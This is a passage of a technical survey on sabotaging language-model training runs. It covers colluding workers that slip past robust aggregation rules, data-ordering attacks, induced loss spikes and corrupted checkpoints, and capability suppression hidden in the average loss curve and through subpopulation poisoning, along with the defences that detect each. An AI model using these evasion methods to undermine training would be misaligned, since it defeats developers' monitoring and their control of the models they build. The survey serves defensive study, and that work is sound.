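The average stalls, but the other three rules now move the parameter in the wrong direction. Those three do better against crude attacks. If the colluders reported −100 each, the average would be about −20, while the median would still be −0.015. But when the colluders shift their values only slightly, a trimmed mean discards the high honest values that would have offset theirs.

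Krum has another weakness when there are many parameters. Suppose an update has d parameters, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ. Two honest updates then differ by a squared distance of about 2dσ², because both contain noise. An update that sits exactly z standard deviations from the mean in every parameter differs from an honest one by about (1 + z²)dσ². At z = 1 the two distances are equal, so a colluder's update is no further from the honest updates than they are from each other. If the colluders all send the same update, the distance between their updates is zero, which makes Krum more likely to select one of them.

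Baruch and colleagues tested this with 51 workers. Their harder task was CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, on which their network of about a million parameters reached 59.6% accuracy without any attack. They then made about 20% of the workers lean by one standard deviation:

| Rule | Relative drop in accuracy | Resulting accuracy, roughly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 28% | 43% |
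| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan (Krum followed by a trimmed mean) | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Guessing would score 10%. With Krum, even 5% of workers were enough to cut accuracy by a third.

The attack did less harm on MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits, than on CIFAR-10. When every worker shifted its update by half a standard deviation and the server averaged the updates, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10. Baruch and colleagues explain that in an easy task the workers' updates quickly align in the right direction, which leaves less variation to hide the attack.

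They don't recommend plain averaging, despite its results, because it fails against cruder attacks. They also claim that their attack evades all existing defences. That was fair in 2019, but the colluders' updates look normal only when each parameter is viewed separately. The colluders all sent the same update, which honest workers with different data practically never do, and that update deviated in the same direction in every parameter. If the noise were independent across a million parameters, an honest worker's deviations, each measured in standard deviations, would add up to about 1,000 in either direction, while a colluder's would add up to a million. Real gradients are correlated, so the true gap is smaller, but a defender can still use it to detect colluders.

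### Pushing against the gradient

In the same year, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, attacked the guarantees behind the median and Krum. Proofs for such rules typically bound the distance between the combined gradient and the true one. What matters for learning is direction. Suppose the optimizer is plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies the gradient by the learning rate η and subtracts the result, without any running averages. If the true gradient is g and the rule outputs a, then for a small step:

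change in loss ≈ −η⟨g, a⟩

The inner product ⟨g, a⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and it is negative when a points against g. The loss falls only if the inner product is positive. A bound on the distance between a and g can't ensure that it is positive once the gradient g is shorter than the bound. Gradients generally shrink as training converges, so the guarantee is weakest near the end of training.

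Their example for the median has five workers. Three honest workers report −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which have a mean of 0.1, and two malicious workers report −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, which came from an honest worker but has the opposite sign to the honest mean. Xie and colleagues prove that when honest workers have only a bare majority, such an attack exists whenever every entry of the mean gradient is smaller than σ/√(h − 1), where h is the number of honest workers. With 13 honest workers, the limit is 0.29σ. For the parameter with a standard deviation of 0.1, that is 0.029, and its mean of 0.02 is below the limit.

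The experiments tested both rules, the median and Krum, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, and each was repeated ten times. After a period of normal training, the attackers replaced some workers' gradients with a negative multiple of the honest average. They controlled 12 workers when the server used the median and 11 when it used Krum. The median failed at every negative multiple tested, and training stalled even when the malicious workers sent only zeros. Krum failed against small multiples, which lie close to the honest gradients, but withstood large ones.

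These attackers controlled 44% to 48% of the workers and knew all the honest gradients. The attack by Baruch and colleagues needed about half as many workers and did not require access to the other workers' data.

Plain averaging would have handled the attack on Krum quite well. If 11 of 25 workers send −0.1 times the honest average, the overall average is (14 − 1.1)/25, or 52%, of the honest one, so SGD would learn about half as fast. AdamW would hardly slow down, because a constant shrinkage cancels out in its updates, as it does with clipping. The steady bias in *A Little Is Enough* would affect AdamW more, because it removes the useful part of the gradient and leaves the noise. Neither paper tested AdamW, which is a considerable gap in the evidence for language models.

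### Rules with memory

The median, trimmed mean and Krum use only the current step's updates. A consistent bias in a worker's updates that looks normal in one step becomes obvious over many, because honest workers' errors partly cancel over time as well as between workers.

Suppose a defender averages each worker's reports for the same parameter over 25 steps. If the noise is independent from step to step, an honest worker's average has a mean of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.1/√25 = 0.02. The colluder's average is still −0.08, which is now five standard errors below the honest mean. An honest worker's average would fall that low about once in 3.5 million tries.

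A smaller lean takes longer to detect. A lean of z standard deviations takes (5/z)² steps to reach five standard errors, so a lean of half a standard deviation takes 100 steps and a lean of a tenth takes 2,500. The smaller lean also removes proportionally less from each step.

*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents a defence based on this, called SafeguardSGD. The server keeps a running sum of each worker's gradients over a short window and a long one. It finds a worker whose sums are close to most others' and expels any worker whose sums are too far from that one. After T steps, noise shifts an honest worker's sum by an amount proportional to √T, while a constant bias shifts a worker's sum by an amount proportional to T.

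In one experiment, ten workers, four of them malicious, trained the ResNet-20 network on CIFAR-10. The network reached 91.7% accuracy using only honest gradients. Under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, SafeguardSGD detected all four malicious workers and kept accuracy at about 92%. Accuracy ended at 21% to 22% with the median, Krum and a related rule called the geometric median.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues also designed an attack against their own defence, in which malicious workers sent the gradient with its sign reversed and its size reduced. When the workers scaled it by 0.7, the defence sometimes caught them and accuracy held. At 0.6, it caught none of them and accuracy fell to 89.3%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was about 60% under the undetected attack and about 68% under attacks the defence could catch. They prove that attackers who stay within the defence's thresholds have a negligible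 influence on convergence, but a loss of eight percentage points would matter to most developers. The older rules did far worse on the same test, with accuracy below 6%.

The method requires someone to run the task on a trusted worker beforehand to set the thresholds. Workers must also keep the same identity, because otherwise a malicious worker could return under a new name with a clean record. The server can clear every worker's record at regular intervals to readmit machines that had only a temporary fault. Accuracy stayed high when Allen-Zhu and colleagues tried this.

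*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) has each worker keep a history instead, by sending a running average of its own gradients, called momentum. If each new gradient makes up 10% of that average, independent noise shrinks to about 23% of its original size, so a consistent shift of one original standard deviation is more than four times the remaining noise. The server then applies centered clipping, which measures how far each worker's message is from a common reference point and shortens any difference above a limit. This restricts how far any worker can pull the average without excluding anyone. The paper reports that this combination consistently beat the earlier rules, and that the exact limit mattered little.

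### When honest workers disagree

Memory helps when the differences between honest workers are temporary. If one worker always trains on legal documents and another on computer code, their gradients differ consistently, and the differences add up over time just as a saboteur's bias does. A strict threshold would exclude honest workers with specialized data, while a loose one would let attackers bias their updates more. Developers who shuffle all their text before dividing it among workers mostly avoid this problem, but it remains when volunteers train on their own private data.

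Attackers can exploit such differences. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) tests its defence against attacks including a "mimic" attack, in which the malicious workers behave honestly for the first 50 steps and then deviate.

Lasting differences also matter in comparing Byzantine workers with workers that follow the rules but train on poisoned data. Earlier theory had found that both do similar damage to the loss on the training data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) finds that Byzantine workers can do more harm to generalization, measured as the gap between a model's loss on its training data and on new data.

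Their measure is uniform stability, which is the largest change in the model's loss on any example when one honest training example changes. With f misbehaving workers out of n, they prove that the extra instability grows as follows for convex losses (bowl-shaped ones, which have no separate valleys to get stuck in):

poisoned data: proportional to f/(n − f)

Byzantine workers: at least proportional to √(f/(n − 2f)), if f ≥ n/3

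In the worst case constructed, the ratio of the generalization error with Byzantine workers to the error with poisoned workers is at least of the order of (n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)), where f of the n workers misbehave. For 15 workers, this expression is 2 when five misbehave and about 3 when seven do. The errors differ because a Byzantine worker can watch the other workers' messages and change its behaviour when a single honest example changes, while a poisoned worker has to commit to its dataset in advance and its updates remain true gradients of the loss.

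The result covers one aggregation rule, SMEA, which averages the n − f gradients that agree best in direction. SMEA examines combinations of parameters, so it can use evidence that the median ignores. But, as defined, it compares every subset of n − f workers, which is about 5 × 10²⁰ subsets for 100 workers and 20 suspected attackers.

For cases where fewer than a third of the workers misbehave, Boudou and colleagues have only a small numerical experiment with 15 workers. It also shows a gap, but they can't say whether the gap is more than a constant factor. Language-model pre-training also differs from the setting they studied, because the model usually sees most of its text only once and has little chance to memorise it. They mention earlier work which found that the two kinds of attacker do comparable harm when honest workers draw fresh examples at every step, which is closer to how developers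 train language models. The result is therefore a weak reason for a developer to fear compromised workers more than poisoned text. A better reason is that a compromised worker can do harm without adding any bad text that a filter could find.

### Honest data in a harmful order

An attacker who controls the order of the training data can slow learning without sending any false gradients. SGD relies on each batch being a roughly random sample of the data, so that the errors of successive batches cancel. The attacker can choose an order that makes the errors add up instead.

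Suppose half of the examples push a parameter by 0.12 and the other half by −0.08. In large shuffled batches, these pushes average out to about 0.02. If the attacker puts all the −0.08 examples first, the parameter moves steadily in the wrong direction for the first half of the run. The second half then has to undo the damage, usually at a lower learning rate, because developers reduce the rate during training.

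*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) trained models on three classification tasks using several such orders, including from low to high loss, from high to low, and alternating between the two. With the same alternating order and batch size, accuracy fell by 80 percentage points on one task, 17.5 on another and 2.4 on the third.

The order of the training examples is easy to check. Developers normally generate it from a random seed, so they can regenerate it and compare it with the order the run actually used. Comparing workers wouldn't expose this attack if they all received their data from the same tampered queue, since their gradients would agree. Inspecting the text wouldn't help either, because every example is genuine.

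Long language-model runs are probably less vulnerable to data reordering than training runs for small image models, though no large experiment has settled the question. Reordering within a short stretch of data changes little, because the optimizer's running averages and the later steps smooth out the effect. An attacker would have to move text across large parts of a dataset of trillions of tokens, which would change the mix of topics and make the training loss drift in ways that engineers might notice. But many developers deliberately change the mix late in training, so a drift then would be less suspicious.

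### How much carries over to language models

The classic experiments used image classifiers with up to a few million parameters, and recent experiments are often small too. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* uses handwritten digits, text generated one character at a time, and an artificial mathematical problem. These experiments establish that updates biased consistently in one direction can pass a filter that ignores earlier updates. Their accuracy figures are a poor guide to how much the same bias would harm a language model, since the optimizer, batch sizes and measure of success are all different.

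Tests on language-model pre-training are rare. *SENTINEL* (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 workers, arranged as eight copies of a pipeline in which each worker holds a few layers of the model and passes its results, called activations, to the next. Two of the eight workers at every stage were malicious. The defence also has a memory, in the form of a running average of what workers send, and it bans workers that deviate from this average. When the malicious workers sent random gradients, it identified all of them without a false alarm, after one step on average. The final validation loss was 3.8, compared with 9.6 without the defence.

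Random gradients are about the easiest attack to catch, so we can learn little from this result about attacks that bias updates subtly. *SENTINEL* does, however, report high detection scores across the other attacks it tried. It also found that false activations can be as dangerous as false gradients, a risk that most work on Byzantine workers ignores. The defence also needs an initial 1,000 steps before it starts checking.

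These attacks are most realistic in open projects, where strangers contribute computing power over the internet. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied them in post-training, the stage after pre-training. In its setting, workers write answers to maths and coding questions, share them as text, and train the model to prefer the better ones. Malicious workers could insert chosen content into the model within 50 rounds. Two defences stopped nearly all of the attacks, one by checking how probable each answer was under the model and the other by having a second model judge it. The attack that got through used correct but needlessly long answers. These make each round take longer for everyone, so the attack mainly reduces the number of training steps per hour.

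A company that trains a model in its own data centre normally averages gradients with an all-reduce and uses no robust rule, for good reasons. Krum would discard all but one worker's gradient at every step. SafeguardSGD would need two running sums for each worker, each with as many entries as the model has parameters. For a model with K2-Horizon's 379 billion parameters, the sums for 128 workers would take about 390 terabytes at four bytes per entry, although shorter summaries might be enough. In an ordinary all-reduce, no machine has every worker's separate gradient, and Wang points out that the source of an error can no longer be identified from the combined result.

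Plain averaging holds up fairly well against a small minority that wants to stay inconspicuous. Wang lists Llama 3's largest model as having trained on 128 equivalent copies, or 128 GPUs per copy. To control 20% of the workers, as in *A Little Is Enough*, an attacker would need about 26 copies, or more than 3,300 GPUs. Someone who could tamper with that many machines would probably find it easier to change the training code, which runs on all of them. Robust aggregation would then fail because no honest majority would remain, and comparing workers would reveal no differences. This case is closer to the experiment in which Baruch and colleagues biased every worker's update, which halved CIFAR-10 accuracy, than to their better-known results with a minority.

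The developer could still check the loss curve, but late in a long run it can fail to reveal the slowdown. Suppose that doubling the amount of training text would lower a model's final loss by 0.02. An attack that wasted a tenth of the run's learning would then raise the final loss by only about 0.003, which is roughly the variation between random seeds that *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* measured. The finished model would be only slightly worse, but a tenth of the money spent on training would have been wasted. The same attack would be easier to see early in training, when the loss falls quickly and engineers can compare the curve with those of earlier runs.

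## Causing loss spikes and divergence

An attacker can't expect a large loss spike to go unnoticed, as a slight slowdown might, because anyone watching the loss curve can see the spike. But spikes also happen without sabotage, and engineers often get the run going again without learning the cause.

### Why honest runs spike

Gradient descent works only if the slope of the loss stays roughly the same over one step. The curvature of a valley is the rate at which its slope changes. If the curvature is c, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate. When c exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so every step lands on the opposite side of the valley and further from the bottom.

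*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a model that has two parameters and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. The bottom of the valley is the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and the curvature across it is w₁² + w₂². With a learning rate of 0.5, the curvature limit is 4. If training starts where the curvature is 5 and the loss is 0.00005, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the loss reaches 0.40 after 13 steps. By then the parameters have moved to a flatter part of the valley, where the curvature is about 3, and the loss falls back towards zero. The data and the arithmetic are correct throughout. If the curvature is too far above the limit, the loss diverges instead of recovering.

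AdamW complicates this because it divides each step by √v, where v is the running average of squared gradients. If gradients shrink tenfold and stay small, √v eventually shrinks tenfold too, and training becomes unstable at a tenth of the earlier curvature. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) identifies this decay of v as the root cause of the spikes it studied. In its experiments, training converged when ε, the constant added to √v, was raised enough to keep the effective curvature below the limit. If gradients suddenly grow, the next few steps are also too long, because v still reflects the earlier, smaller gradients.

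Attention can also become unstable. For each earlier token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, from a query and a key. It then uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 1 and 0 give weights of 73% and 27%, while scores of 20 and 0 give the first token almost all the weight. If the scores keep growing during training, a small change in the parameters can abruptly switch the model's attention from one token to another.

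Low-precision arithmetic can turn otherwise harmless growth in a model's logits into a failure. The model's last layer produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the predicted probabilities. AdamW tends to make this shared constant drift, because it rescales the gradients for common and rare tokens differently. But between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even whole numbers, so logits of 300.0 and 300.9 would both become 300, although the second token should be about 2.5 times as likely as the first.

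Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, trained 28-million-parameter models with the last layer at three levels of precision. The least precise version diverged first and the usual mixed-precision version diverged later, while the 32-bit version stayed stable with all five random seeds. They also trained 404-million-parameter models for about 12 times as long as is usually considered efficient. Two of these had nearly the same loss for most of training, but then the loss of the one with the higher learning rate rose and never recovered. Chen and colleagues call this a "time-bomb" spike. They used unusually high learning rates and no weight decay to provoke these failures, and acknowledge that the findings may not carry over to larger models.

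Training can diverge without sabotage in practical projects. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports jumps in the training loss, after which the loss did not recover with further training. The jumps occurred with several random orderings of the data.

The data alone rarely explains a spike, as Google's engineers found when they replayed PaLM's batches. In *K2-Horizon*, the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models saw the same batches at every step, but engineers had to roll back the smaller model 43 times and the larger one 13 times. The smaller model's learning rate was twice as high, which may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues found that skipping the batches that set off a spike only postponed the next one. A spike therefore seems to need both a trigger and a model that is already close to instability.

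An attacker could in principle introduce a bad gradient or make the run less stable. Engineers can look for a bad gradient, but if the attacker made the run less stable, ordinary batches would set off the spikes and every gradient would be correct for the model as it stood. Researchers don't yet know which mechanism causes most spikes in large runs, so engineers can't yet rule out accidental causes.

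### One corrupted gradient in AdamW

An error in a single gradient enters both of AdamW's running averages, m and v. The new gradient has weight 1 − β₁ in m, and its square has weight 1 − β₂ in v. The part of the update that depends on these averages is −ηm/(√v + ε).

Suppose that one gradient has a wrong value G, much larger than usual, and that all later gradients are correct. With β₁ = 0.9, the error makes m about 0.1G and √v about G√(1 − β₂). G cancels when AdamW divides one by the other, so the size of the next step hardly depends on how large the error was. The choice of β₂ matters a great deal, however:

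| Effect on one parameter, without clipping | β₂ = 0.95 | β₂ = 0.999 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First step after the error | 0.45η | 3.2η |
| Total movement due to the error | 5.8η | 32η |
| Steps until v is nearly normal, if G was 1,000 times the usual size | about 210 | about 6,900 |

An ordinary step is about 0.23η when the gradients are mostly noise. With β₂ = 0.95, the first bad step is therefore only about twice the usual length. The steps after it do more harm because they continue in the same wrong direction, whereas ordinary noise tends to cancel. Once the error has decayed out of m, the parameter hardly moves, because AdamW still divides correct gradients by an inflated √v.

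An even larger error can stop learning permanently. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so a gradient above roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ overflows when squared. The computer then records v as infinite, and the gradient part of the update becomes zero. Later steps can't repair this, because each one keeps 95% of the previous v, which is still infinite. Any checkpoint that includes the optimizer state will preserve the problem.

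### What clipping prevents

Clipping multiplies every entry of an oversized gradient by τ/‖g‖, the limit divided by the norm, before AdamW uses it. This usually keeps v from becoming infinite and greatly reduces an error that affects the whole gradient.

If huge errors replace every gradient entry in a model with a billion parameters, a normal gradient norm of 0.5 and a clipping limit of 1.0, clipping shrinks them to about twice the normal size. If an error affects only one entry, that entry is still about 60,000 times its normal size after clipping, but AdamW limits how far a single parameter can move. Errors in 1% of the entries do more damage, because those entries are still 20 times their normal size after clipping, and ten million parameters each move about 0.44η in a wrong direction. In all three cases, clipping shrinks any correct part of the gradient to almost nothing, so the model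 learns hardly anything from that batch.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, by Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, describes a case in which clipping discards the batch. The gradient norm is computed from a sum of squares, so it can overflow to infinity while every entry is still finite. Clipping then multiplies the gradient by τ/∞ = 0, which sets it all to zero. (If an entry is infinite, multiplying it by zero gives NaN, which usually stops the run.) AdamW still updates the parameters, but only with the old average m, whose direction may be outdated.

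In data-parallel training, one worker's huge value could make the norm of the averaged gradient infinite, which would waste every other worker's computation for that step. If this happened at every step, m would decay toward zero within a few dozen steps and learning would stop. Engineers usually log the norm before clipping, so the infinite value would reveal the problem immediately.

### How much damage injected faults do

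Altenbernd and colleagues tested these effects by flipping bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications while training language models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU. Only flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale, measurably affected the loss.

The effect of an error also depended on where in the calculation it occurred. Errors in the forward pass, where the model makes its predictions, sometimes caused small spikes that disappeared immediately. Errors in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, raised the gradient norm from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and in some runs to infinity. Training continued through repeated loss spikes when clipping was on, but without clipping, one corrupted gradient made v infinite and training stalled.

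They then varied how often the fault occurred, using the smallest model and ten random seeds:

| Steps with a fault | Evaluation loss after 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4.30 ± 0.006 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 ± 0.003 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 ± 0.018 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 ± 0.046 |
| Every step | 7.38 ± 0.073 |

A loss of 4.30 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1.4%, and a loss of 7.38 means a probability of about 0.06%.

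The result for one step in 1,000 equals the baseline, but these runs lasted only 1,000 steps, so each had about one faulty step. This shows that the model can recover from a single error, which a separate experiment confirmed. A one-step fault in the middle of training left the final loss at 4.30, while a fault lasting nine consecutive steps raised it to 4.35. A rate of one in 1,000 could still be harmful over hundreds of thousands of steps.

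Longer runs of 10,000 steps had a fault about once every 100 steps, lasting between one and five steps:

| Model | No faults | With faults | With faults, repeating flagged steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 million parameters | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

The models with faults finished at a loss that the fault-free models had reached 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. With about 100 faults per run, each fault set training back roughly 30 to 40 steps. The same increase in loss would amount to many more steps late in training, when the loss falls more slowly.

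The last column shows the defence that Altenbernd and colleagues propose. Their detector tracks the average update size in each parameter group and flags sudden changes. It is more sensitive when the gradient norm has also jumped. Any suspicious step is repeated before training continues. This restored the loss at all three model sizes and added about 1% to the training time.

These were stress tests. The faults were far more frequent than in real clusters, and for the longer runs the experimenters chose the calculations in which faults had done the most harm. They also used β₂ = 0.999, which makes AdamW more sensitive to a sudden error than the 0.95 used for K2-Horizon. However, they avoided the most destructive bits, choosing ones that had a large effect but rarely produced NaN values. They had only one GPU, so they couldn't measure how an error spreads between workers. Averaging over 1,000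 workers would reduce an error of 10¹⁹ only to 10¹⁶.

The experiment was also an easy test of the repair, because the experimenters switched the fault off before repeating the step. An intermittent hardware fault will often be absent the second time, but altered training code would normally produce the same wrong result again, and engineers might conclude that the first result had been correct. To detect the alteration, they would have to repeat the step with a trusted copy of the code.

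### Large jumps and lasting damage

Repairing the steps that look worst may miss the errors that matter most. TrainSDC, a study by Xia and colleagues, found that errors in queries and keys do the most lasting damage, yet the loss gives little warning of them. The study attributes this to softmax, which turns even badly wrong scores into weights that add up to 1, so attention's outputs have a normal size. The model still attends to the wrong tokens, which makes the gradients it learns from wrong too.

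This seems to conflict with the finding by Altenbernd and colleagues that forward-pass errors do little harm, but Xia and colleagues could detect smaller effects. Their fault-free runs ended less than 0.0005 apart, while Altenbernd and colleagues compared the damage with differences between seeds of about 0.006. Some of the damage Xia and colleagues found might have been too small for Altenbernd and colleagues to detect.

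TrainSDC protects training in three ways:

- It computes the queries and keys twice and compares short digital fingerprints of the results.
- It compares how much each worker's internal signal grows across selected layers with the median of the other workers.
- It multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before computing the gradients and divides the gradients by the same number afterwards. This changes how the computer stores the gradients, so that a flipped exponent bit is more likely to shrink a number than to enlarge it.

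If either of the first two checks fails, the system discards the step's gradients and recomputes them. Xia and colleagues tested the system on untrained copies of Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, with 813 faults in the last 814 steps of each run. When each fault corrupted 100,000 values, unprotected training diverged, while the protected models finished within 0.001 of the loss of a fault-free run. The protection slowed training by 1.65% for the Llama model and 6.76% for the Qwen model.

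A detector that reacted only to loss spikes was also tested for comparison. When each fault corrupted just ten values, the Llama model's final loss was 0.0172 too high both with this detector and without any protection. For the Qwen model, the detector reduced the excess only from 0.0230 to 0.0217. A developer who responded to every visible spike would therefore have prevented almost none of this damage.

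They found the detector from Altenbernd and colleagues more useful, but it removed only about 40% of the damage from these small faults and slowed training by 11% to 12%, compared with about 1% in the original study. The detector's work per step depends mainly on the number of parameters, so it probably takes a larger share of the time when batches are small, as they were here.

All of this evidence comes from barely trained models, which had seen only about 100 million tokens. TrainSDC also targets brief hardware errors. If someone changed the code that every worker runs, the two computations of the queries and keys would still match, and so would the results from different workers.

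### What developers do about spikes

The usual first response to a loss spike is to go back to a checkpoint. For K2-Horizon, engineers saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, and a program that monitored the loss automatically restarted the run after a severe spike. Many spikes need no response. *K2-V2* reports that the same team rolled back its earlier model only after wide spikes, which last for many steps. According to *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a model with about 300 billion parameters, narrow spikes had minimal impact, but wide ones sometimes reduced benchmark scores almost to the level of guessing.

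Rolling back doesn't remove the underlying instability. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls simple rollbacks inadequate as a long-term solution because the spikes came back. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a small router chooses the parts of the network that process each token. After a spike, DeepSeek's system rolls training back a short way, then has the router use slightly older parameters for a while, which breaks a feedback loop between the router and the rest of the model. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), an engineer's summary of the report, puts the extra training time at about 20% while this mode is active.

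Developers can also skip the data or the update that triggered the spike. PaLM's engineers skipped batches. The system in *Every FLOP Counts* skips the affected update and returns its data to the queue at random, so the model can still learn from it. Chen and colleagues tried ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss, which removed the visible spikes but made the model learn less well.

SPAM, a spike-aware variant of Adam, resets the running average m for parameters whose gradients spike, so that the spike doesn't keep pushing those parameters in the wrong direction. Altenbernd and colleagues consider it an open question whether this would work for hardware faults, because one fault can corrupt so many gradients that the optimizer would constantly be resetting m.

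Other methods make the model itself less prone to spikes. QK-Norm rescales queries and keys before the model compares them, which keeps attention scores from growing without limit. For the last layer, developers can add z-loss, a small penalty for large logits, or remove the shared drift after each step. Chen and colleagues propose training that layer with SGD and momentum instead of AdamW. They found all three last-layer methods prevented the late divergence in their small models, with little overhead.

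Lowering the learning rate also works. *COPUS* (2026) notes that the engineers who trained OPT, Meta's 2022 language model, lowered it before restarting after an instability. In the chemistry models, a much lower learning rate prevented the irreversible jumps but made training slower and the final loss higher.

### Whether a visible spike is a weak weapon

One conspicuous loss spike achieves very little against a developer who saves checkpoints often. K2-Horizon's largest model needed 40 rollbacks during pre-training. The longest went back 4,217 steps, less than 1% of the 450,000 steps in the finished run. In the first phase of training, 69% of the spikes occurred during steps that engineers later discarded, so those spikes had no effect on the final model. Half of the remaining spikes lasted four steps or fewer.

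Repeated spikes do more harm than a single one, and the same run shows how bad they can get without sabotage. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run restarted from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and of the first six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked again almost immediately. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. The run then restarted more than forty times from the checkpoint at step 200,500, until an engineer went back to step 200,000.

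The K2 Team treated the run's 40 rollbacks as ordinary instability, though each went back more than 250 steps and together they undid over 10,000. A saboteur who caused a few extra spikes in such a run might well escape suspicion. The same number of rollbacks would have looked strange in the 36-billion-parameter model from the same project, which needed only five in 1.1 million steps.

But repetition also gives engineers more chances to find the cause. The K2 Team set no limit on restarts from the same checkpoint, because repeated failures at one step alert an engineer to a bad checkpoint. They would have had little other warning, since in their analysis an unusually high gradient norm predicted a spike only in the last ten steps before it, when the spike may already have begun. An attacker who wanted to delay a run by months would have to cause spikes so often that somebody would investigate,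 whatever the cause looked like at first.

The response to repeated spikes may do more lasting harm than the spikes. If engineers lower the learning rate and leave it low, the model learns less from every later step. If they switch on a slower training mode for long periods, the run takes longer. They might make either choice for good reasons and never connect the slowdown with an attack.

Corrupted checkpoints are the stronger objection to the view that spikes are a weak form of sabotage. A rollback helps only if the saved state is sound, and the loss may not show whether it is. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the run that later failed looked almost the same as the healthy one for most of training. Restarting it from a few hundred steps before the divergence would have restored much the same problem. A digital signature on the checkpoint wouldn't help either, because it proves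 only that the file hasn't changed since the run saved it. Logit size would have been a better guide, since the logits grew faster in the run that failed.

If only the optimizer state is damaged, engineers can discard it and keep the model's parameters. The K2 Team did this for an unrelated reason, a change of data halfway through pre-training, and then raised the learning rate gradually over 1,000 steps. If the parameters are damaged, engineers need a checkpoint from before the damage, and developers don't keep every checkpoint. The K2 Team deleted most of its older ones to save space, usually keeping one for every 5,000 steps. If someone had damaged that run's parameters at step 300,000 and engineers had discovered it at step 400,000, the engineers would have had to repeat at least 100,000 steps, or 22% of pre-training.

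## Suppressing particular capabilities while the overall loss looks normal

Capability suppression may not show up on the main loss curve at all, because the curve averages over all the training text and one subject is usually a small part of it. A loss spike, by contrast, is visible on that curve even when its cause is unknown.

### What an average can hide

The overall loss is the sum of the losses on each subject, weighted by the subject's share of the tokens:

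overall loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

The overall loss weights the loss on each subject by that subject's share of the tokens. If chemistry makes up 1% of the tokens and its loss rises by 0.3, the overall loss rises by 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. Measuring the loss on chemistry text separately shows the full rise of 0.3. If that loss was 2.0 before, the typical probability the model gives the correct token in chemistry text has fallen from 13.5% to 10.0%.

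A rise of 0.003 in the average is about the same size as the difference between unsabotaged runs of small models. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.0027, as in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, and the results follow a normal distribution, two unsabotaged runs will differ by more than 0.003 about 43% of the time. Seed variation may be smaller in large runs, but a developer would still need a very accurate forecast, or a second identical run, to recognise a rise of 0.003 as abnormal.

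The smaller the subject, the more the average hides:

| Subject's share of tokens | Rise in overall loss if the subject's loss rises by 0.3 | Rise in the subject's loss that would move the average by 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.003 | 1 |
| 0.25% | 0.00075 | 4 |

The same thing happens within a subject, because most words in a chemistry text are ordinary English. If 5% of its tokens carry the chemical facts and the loss on those tokens rises by 2, the average loss on chemistry text rises by only 0.1.

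### The argument for an unnoticed attack

The averaging example shows only that the main curve could miss the damage. To conclude that someone could suppress a capability in a real run without anyone noticing, we need four premises:

- The capability depends on data or parameters that the attacker can separate from the rest.
- The damage persists as training continues.
- The developer's evaluations don't cover the area.
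- If a weak result does turn up, the developer blames the data or the design of the model.

An attacker needs either a gap in the tests or an innocent explanation for the weakness, but not both, because a weakness that no test covers doesn't have to be explained. The attacker also needs the data or parameters behind the targeted capability to be separable from the rest. Otherwise, the damage would spread to other subjects and show up in the average loss.

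### Poisoning one group of inputs

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski et al., 2020) tested separability in classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. The attackers added training examples that resembled a chosen group but were mislabeled. The paper distinguishes target damage, the loss of accuracy within the group, from collateral damage, the loss of accuracy elsewhere. *Fragile Giants* (2024) describes the target of such attacks as a whole distribution of inputs, so the damage has to carry over to examples the attacker has never seen.

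Jagielski and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 photographs into 100 groups by similarity. In their larger network, the five worst-affected groups lost 61.6 percentage points of accuracy on average, while accuracy on other images fell by 1.3 points. For one group, 126 poisoned images in a training set of about 25,000 raised the error to 74%. They also attacked BERT, a language model, which classified film reviews as positive or negative. The five worst-affected groups of reviews lost 30.3 points on average, while accuracy on other reviews fell by less than one point.

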